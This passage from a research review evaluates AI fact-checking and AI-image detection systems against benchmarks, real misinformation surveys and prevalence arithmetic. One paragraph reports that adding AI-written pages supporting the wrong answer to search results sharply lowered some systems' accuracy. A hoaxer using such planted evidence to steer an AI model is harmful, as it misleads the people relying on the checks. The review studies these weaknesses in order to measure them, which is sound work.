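He and colleagues then ran DEFAME with each of the six models. Macro-F1 was 2 to 11 points higher on the claims answerable from older knowledge. They think memory inflated these scores, but such claims may also be easier to check by searching, because pages about them have accumulated online for years. Using older knowledge to work out that someone is too young for the Senate is also legitimate fact-checking.

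On the 154 claims that no model seemed able to answer from memory, the six models' macro-F1 scores ranged from 39% to 56%. A checker that rejected every claim would have been 68% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy of any of the models. These results look far worse than those on VeriTaS, partly because the correct answer for nearly a fifth of the claims is "not enough evidence", which is almost absent from VeriTaS.

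### Old news with new pictures

A post can also be unfamiliar because someone has changed its form. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Drifting Away from Truth*, made DriftBench to test this. They took 2,000 genuine and 2,000 mismatched image-text pairs from NewsCLIPpings and used GPT-4o and the image generator FLUX.1 to make six kinds of variant, for a total of 16,000 items. Some variants reword the text, some have a newly generated version of the photograph, and some tell an invented story.

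Rewording the text made little difference to the six systems they tested. Replacing the photograph with a generated version lowered accuracy by 10 to 19 points:

| System | Original pairs | Same text, regenerated picture |
|---|---|---|
| CMIE | 91% | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88% | 72% |
| SNIFFER | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 64% |
| LEMMA | 80% | 69% |
| Qwen-VL | 74% | 64% |

A search for a newly generated picture is unlikely to find the original article, so systems that rely on matching pages lose their best evidence. Most of them also rejected more true news when its picture was regenerated. GPT-4o mini accepted 76% of the genuine image-text pairs but only 36% of those with a regenerated picture.

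Some of these rejections may be reasonable. One caption is about Prince Harry's return to Afghanistan, and the original photograph shows him with a military helicopter. The generated version shows a soldier in a helicopter, but it is not a photograph of the prince. DriftBench still labels the pair as real, so GPT-4o mini lost credit for pointing out a mismatch. Three annotators had judged that nearly all the variants they checked kept the original meaning, but an image can do that without being a record of the event. The true loss of accuracy is therefore probably smaller than 10 to 19 points.

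False evidence reduced accuracy more. When Li and colleagues added AI-written pages supporting the wrong answer to the search results for the regenerated pictures, LEMMA's accuracy fell from 69% to 42% and GPT-4o mini's from 64% to 45%, while SNIFFER's fell by only three points. A hoaxer who publishes several supporting pages could mislead some of these systems without changing the post.

### Do fact-checking systems beat the model alone?

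DEFAME's large lead over GPT-4o in its creators' test showed the value of searching, since GPT-4o had no search. VeriTaS allows a fairer comparison, because Rothermel and colleagues ran the same models with a simple search tool and inside DEFAME. Three of them had also helped to create DEFAME, so they had no reason to make it look bad. These are the errors on the claims from early 2026:

| Model | All claims: model with search | All claims: DEFAME | Claims with images: model with search | Claims with images: DEFAME |
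|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.183 | 0.282 | 0.134 | 0.157 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.275 | 0.450 | 0.250 | 0.318 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.360 | 0.465 | 0.328 | 0.344 |

DEFAME performed worse than the plain model with search in every case. Much of the difference came from videos, which DEFAME was not designed for. On claims with images, the gap was small for two of the three models. The plain model's search tool may also have had an advantage, because Rothermel and colleagues describe a date limit for it but no block on fact-checking sites. Even so, these results give no evidence that DEFAME's extra stages help a recent model.

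Loki, another fact-checking system, did far worse, with errors between 1.1 and 1.6 for the same three models. Answering 0 to every claim would have produced smaller errors. With Claude, Loki rejected most of the true claims.

The extra stages did help GPT-4o. In Braun and colleagues' own test on recent claims, DEFAME's accuracy fell from 70% to 63% when they allowed only one round of searching. Newer models may already plan their searches and look for missing information without an external program directing them. If so, a fixed procedure mostly hinders them.

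Smaller models don't necessarily benefit from more searching. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested several search procedures on 293 text claims with a 9-billion-parameter model. Procedures that let the model ask follow-up questions or choose its own tools needed two to nine times as many model calls as a single search, but did not consistently improve accuracy.

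One test used small collections that contained the right evidence. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that it should have labelled true or false, although the model had all the necessary evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases the model reached no verdict, and in the other 18 the system's safety rules overturned its verdict. One claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers. The model correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted this, but wrote "supported" as its verdict. A rule detected the contradiction and changed the answer to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

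When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small collections with about twenty million Wikipedia passages and full archives of web pages, finding evidence became the larger problem. Accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of the more elaborate procedures recovered the loss. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) also identifies search as the main weakness. Across its tests on text claims, giving models the evidence chosen by human annotators raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. On climate claims, poor search results hurt performance so much that models trained to judge the claim alone beat the two best systems from a 2025 fact-checking competition.

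The same seems to hold for posts with images. *RW-Post* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on posts that Snopes had checked. When the models received the fact-checkers' evidence, they were more accurate and their explanations matched the evidence better. A newsroom can't supply that evidence for a new hoax, because collecting it is most of the fact-checker's work.

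## Do the benchmarks match what appears in real feeds?

A benchmark score is an average over the items the benchmark's creators chose. It predicts how accurate a detector will be on a social media feed only if the feed contains similar kinds of false posts in similar proportions. Several surveys of real misinformation show which kinds are common, and a few studies have tried to measure how much AI-generated material feeds contain.

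### Fact-checked images up to 2023

The largest survey done by hand, *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), covers English-language fact-checks. Its 83 trained raters in India and the United States read fact-checks of 135,838 false or misleading claims between November 2021 and November 2023. They recorded whether each claim depended on an image, a video or a sound recording. For claims that depended on an image, they also recorded how the image misled people if they could still open the original post or an archived copy. They treated the fact-checker's article as correct and did not judge the claims themselves.

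About 80% of the recent claims depended on media. Images had been the most common type, but by 2023 more than 60% of the claims with media involved video, which image-text benchmarks leave out.

The most common tactic with images in every period was to describe falsely what they showed, often without altering them. One picture that supposedly showed a hotel in Nakuru, Kenya, was of the Marina Bay Sands resort in Singapore. Images that only carried a written claim were the next most common, and altered or fabricated images were the least common over the period as a whole. AI-made images were a tiny part of the altered and fabricated ones until early 2023, but by the end of that year they were nearly as common as ordinary photo edits.

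Some of that rise may come from fact-checkers' interest in AI. In early 2023 many organisations checked the same few AI images, such as one of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket. Dufour and colleagues counted each image once, so these repeats did not inflate the count, but fact-checkers who are looking for AI images will also find more of them. However, the count may miss some AI images, because the raters recorded an image as AI-made only if fact-checkers had identified it as such, and they saw some likely AI images that had not been identified.

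### The share of AI-made content since then

AI-generated content has become much more common in fact-checks since 2023. Rothermel and colleagues found that by the last quarter of 2025, AI-generated images or videos appeared in more than 25% of claims in the fact-checks behind VeriTaS, the benchmark that adds new claims every quarter.

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which coordinates a network of fact-checkers, reports lower figures. EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026) covers 1,605 articles that 38 organisations published in December 2025. Of these, 252 were about AI-made or AI-altered content, a record 16%. The share dropped in May 2026 and then rose by four points to 15%, or 210 of 1,361 articles. EDMO thinks the rise was probably due to a fad for AI-generated "fan cams" during the men's football World Cup, so a single trend can noticeably change a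 month's figure.

The VeriTaS figure draws on fact-checkers worldwide but includes only claims whose original post a program could retrieve. It also relies on language models to label whether media are genuine. Those labels matched human labels only 73% of the time, so the true share could be well above or below 25%. Even so, both sources suggest that most fact-checked claims still do not involve AI-made content.

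### How misleading posts on X use images

Borenstein and colleagues studied the tactics in their 26,979 posts from X, all of which users had corrected. They defined 25 ways an image and text can mislead, sorted these into nine groups, and had the vision-language model Qwen3.5 choose one of the 25 for each post. They also gave the model the users' corrections.

| Group | How common it was | What it includes |
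|---|---|---|
| Slanted | Most common: over 7,000 posts, or at least 26% | Exaggeration, biased presentation, irrelevant evidence, bad science |
| Decorative | Second | An image that plays no part in the deception |
| Mismatch | Third | An image of a different event, person, place or time |
| Fake image | Less common than the three above | AI-generated images, forged documents, staged scenes |
| Manipulated image | About as common as fake images | Added, removed or replaced objects, altered text |
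| Unreliable source, denial that a real image is genuine, and other | Under 800 posts together, or about 3% | Satire taken seriously, impostor accounts |

The remaining group consists of images that contain a false written claim, which the post merely repeats.

Slanted posts often use genuine material. One post claimed that Apple and Google had banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on all devices, above a news report that it was blocked in their app stores in Italy and some other countries. The group also includes charts and maps based on pseudoscience, such as earthquake forecasts, so the 26% covers more than genuine images presented selectively.

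Forged and AI-generated images were about equally common. Each was more common than any kind of edit except altered text, such as a changed headline or a made-up sports statistic.

The order of the groups is uncertain because the model's labels are uncertain. On a sample of about 100 posts, the model assigned the same group as a human expert 49% of the time, while two experts agreed 65% of the time. When Borenstein and colleagues ran the model again on the same posts, it assigned the same group as before 72% of the time.

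In a separate check, two experts reviewed labels the model had proposed and judged 79% of them correct. This was an easier test, because a proposed label can seem acceptable even if the expert would have chosen another. The sample included up to 20 posts per label, however common the label was, so 79% isn't the model's accuracy over the whole collection. The check covered only nine posts labelled "slanted", and the experts judged eight of those labels correct.

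The model may also have undercounted mismatches. On a sample of 3,629 items from AMMeBa, it identified 72% of the images that raters had classed as falsely described. If it missed a similar share on X, mismatches could be more common there than their third-place ranking suggests. *The Synthetic Media Shift*, which also used Community Notes, classed 60% of image posts as genuine images in a misleading context. The two results may well be compatible, since that category probably includes many of the posts that Borenstein and colleagues call slanted or decorative.

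The mix also varies with subject and language. Mismatched images are especially common in posts about armed conflict, and AI-generated images in posts about technology and science. Japanese posts include many pseudoscientific earthquake predictions, while Portuguese posts often add decorative pictures to false claims about sport and celebrities. A detector that does well on one country's feed could therefore do much worse on another's, even if the generators are the same.

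### Common tactics with few test items

Benchmarks cover some of these tactics with hundreds of thousands of items and others with almost none:

| Tactic | How common it is in the surveys | Coverage in benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph with a false description | First in AMMeBa, third on X | Real cases in VERITE, 5Pils-OOC and M4FC; many more artificial ones in NewsCLIPpings |
| Exaggerated or selectively presented evidence | First on X | Very little: 192 of the 25,000 claims in VeriTaS fail because of missing context |
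| Picture that only decorates a false text | Second on X | Many pairs in COSMOS; VERITE excludes them |
| Screenshots and other images containing text | About 80% of AMMeBa's images contain text | Included in collections of fact-checks, but seldom scored separately |
| Forged documents | About as common as AI images on X | No well-known benchmark |
| Misleading charts and maps | No separate figure | No well-known benchmark of charts made to deceive |
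| AI-generated images | Over 25% of VeriTaS claims in late 2025, including videos | Many large benchmarks |
| Swapped faces and altered expressions | No separate figure | More than 120,000 edited faces in DGM4 |

NewsCLIPpings and DGM4 are large because a program can swap photographs or faces without human help. It is harder to automatically generate convincing exaggerations with reliable labels. People also find such cases hard to label. When Borenstein and colleagues checked posts that the model had labelled as misrepresenting an image's relevance, they accepted only three labels out of eight. A benchmark for slanted posts would need clearer definitions or several acceptable answers per post.

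The count in VeriTaS is low partly because its scoring stops as soon as a claim fails on truth, so an outright exaggeration counts as false rather than as missing context. VeriTaS probably contains many more slanted claims than 192, but nobody can compute a separate score for them from its labels.

The lack of tests for decorative images matters less. If the false report of the Averley dam burst came with an ordinary picture of the town hall, a checker would only need to verify the text, and text-only benchmarks such as AVeriTeC test that. Decorative images still belong in an image-text benchmark, because a detector may wrongly treat a genuine, relevant picture as evidence that the story is true.

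Text inside images is a more serious gap. In AMMeBa, most images with a false description had that description written on the image. NewsCLIPpings pairs a news photograph with a separate caption, so a system can score well on it without being able to read words in a picture. Screenshots often show social media posts, and some show news articles that no newspaper published. They add further difficulties because a forged screenshot may contain no photograph, and reverse image search is less useful for pictures that are mostly text.

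### Why the surveys cannot show how much of a feed is false

All of these surveys start from posts that somebody has already found misleading. They can estimate what share of known false posts use AI, but not what share of all posts are false.

Known false posts are not a random sample of false posts either. Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) counts nearly 440 fact-checking projects worldwide. They can investigate only a tiny part of what people post, and they choose claims that are spreading or seem harmful. A Community Note requires a contributor to see the post, doubt it and write a correction. Posts with small audiences and fakes that nobody has recognised are probably missing from both sources.

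The way researchers identify AI content can also leave some of it out. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) uses a language model to sort misleading posts on X by the text of their Community Notes. If a note's writer corrects the claim without noticing that the picture is AI-generated, the post counts as ordinary misinformation.

### What rarity does to precision

Prevalence, the share of images that really are fabricated, strongly affects how many of a detector's flags are right. If π is the prevalence, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

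precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

The system with the highest balanced accuracy on WildAIGC-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 1.57% in the tests by Yu and colleagues. Nearly half of that benchmark's images are AI-made or AI-edited, a proportion that depends on how its creators collected them. These are the results of applying the same error rates to 100,000 images at different prevalences:

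| Share fabricated | Fabricated images flagged | Genuine images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30,000 | 785 | 97% |
| 10% | 6,000 | 1,413 | 81% |
| 1% | 600 | 1,554 | 28% |
| 0.1% | 60 | 1,568 | 4% |

The 1% prevalence is hypothetical. At that prevalence, a platform that automatically labelled every flagged image as fake would be wrong more than seven times in ten. A fact-checker could still use the flags to decide what to look at first, because 28 in 100 flagged images would be fabricated, compared with 1 in 100 in the feed. But the detector would miss 400 of the 1,000 fabricated images.

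The false-positive rate is uncertain because it is based on 10 mistakes in 638 photographs. The true rate for similar photographs could plausibly be between 0.9% and 2.9%. At 1% prevalence, that range would put precision between about 17% and 42%. The false-positive rate may be higher still for ordinary phone pictures.

When fakes are rare, lowering the false-positive rate improves precision far more than raising recall. If 1% of images were fake, cutting the false-positive rate from 1.57% to 0.1% would raise precision to 86%, while raising recall to 100% without changing the false-positive rate would raise it to only 39%. To confirm a false-positive rate as low as 0.1%, researchers would need thousands of genuine images, many more than most benchmarks of circulating fakes contain.

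### Attempts to measure prevalence

Several studies suggest that AI-generated images now make up more than 1% of some feeds. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) reports that a detector classed 12.3% of images and about 1% of texts as AI-generated in posts from X about the 2024 US presidential election.

The share of flagged images is not the prevalence, because some flags are wrong and the detector misses some AI images. If *q* is the share flagged, the formula

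π = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

gives an estimate of the true share. If the detector had Gemini's error rates on WildAIGC-Bench, 12.3% flagged would mean that about 18% of the images were AI-made. If it had the average error rates of the ten visual detectors on that benchmark (28% recall and 12% false positives), it would mean about 5%. The election study's detector may have been better or worse than these on its own images, but the calculation shows how much the answer depends on error rates that researchers have to measure on the same kind of post.

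About 10% of the people who shared images in that study accounted for 80% of the AI-generated ones. Users of the same platform could therefore see very different numbers of AI-generated images, depending on whom they follow.

Human judgement avoids some of these errors, but it limits the sample. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and had experts examine 500. The experts judged 177 of them, or 35%, to be generated or manipulated. The researchers found the posts by searching for words connected with AI or with risks to areas such as elections and public health, so this figure does not show the prevalence on those platforms. Their definition also covers computer graphics and edits made without AI. They cite a June 2025 audit by the research organisation AI Forensics, which searched for common hashtags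 unrelated to AI and found AI-generated content in about a quarter of the top results on Instagram and TikTok. Top search results aren't a random sample either, but they are closer to what an ordinary user might see.

Counting only the posts that platforms label as AI-generated would underestimate the amount of AI content. An average of 9% of the posts on risky topics carried such a label, but the platforms had missed many other AI posts. When Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded AI content that still had its standard identifying signals, the platforms labelled only 61% of it.

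For text, *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) applies a detector to about 2.4 million posts from Medium, Quora and Reddit, dated January 2022 to October 2024. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so most flags on earlier posts are probably false alarms, and researchers can use them to estimate the detector's error rate on the same platforms.

### A detector running on whole platforms

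Meta, which has access to all the posts on its platforms, has run the closest thing to a test on an unselected stream. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small vision-language model that the company ran on every post with more than 500 views, or millions of posts a day. This selects posts by popularity, regardless of whether anyone found them suspicious.

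On test data from Facebook, Instagram and Threads, the model had a precision of 89% and a recall of 85%. Its precision may differ on live posts because it depends on the share of posts that are AI-generated. Yang and colleagues built the test data with the same procedure as the training data, in which 15% of the examples were AI-generated. If the test data had the same mix, the false-positive rate was about 2%, and precision would fall to about 31% in a feed where 1% of posts were AI-generated.

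The test labels are also partly guesses. A post counted as AI-generated if its text or comments mentioned AI, or if an earlier version of the model suggested a related keyword. People then confirmed groups of similar posts. A realistic fake that nobody had questioned could easily have been labelled genuine.

Meta reduced the effect of false alarms by acting on accounts instead of single posts. It looked for creators with too many flagged posts, exempted those with high engagement, and showed the others' posts less often to new and infrequent users. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of genuine posts and its mistakes are independent, an account with 20 genuine posts will have five or more flagged only about 4 times in 100,000. In practice, the mistakes are probably not independent, since one photographer's heavy editing could trigger false alarms repeatedly.

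After six weeks, the change had increased the number of posts that infrequent users viewed by 0.21%. This figure doesn't measure how many of the flags were correct.

When AI images are more common, detecting them becomes easier, but detecting false news does not. Suppose that 12% of the images in a feed are AI-made, 1% of the posts are false, and 15% of those false posts use an AI image. With Gemini's error rates, a detector would flag about 8,600 of 100,000 images, and about 84% of those would be AI-made. Only about 100 of the flagged images would come from false posts, and the detector would miss the other 900 false posts.
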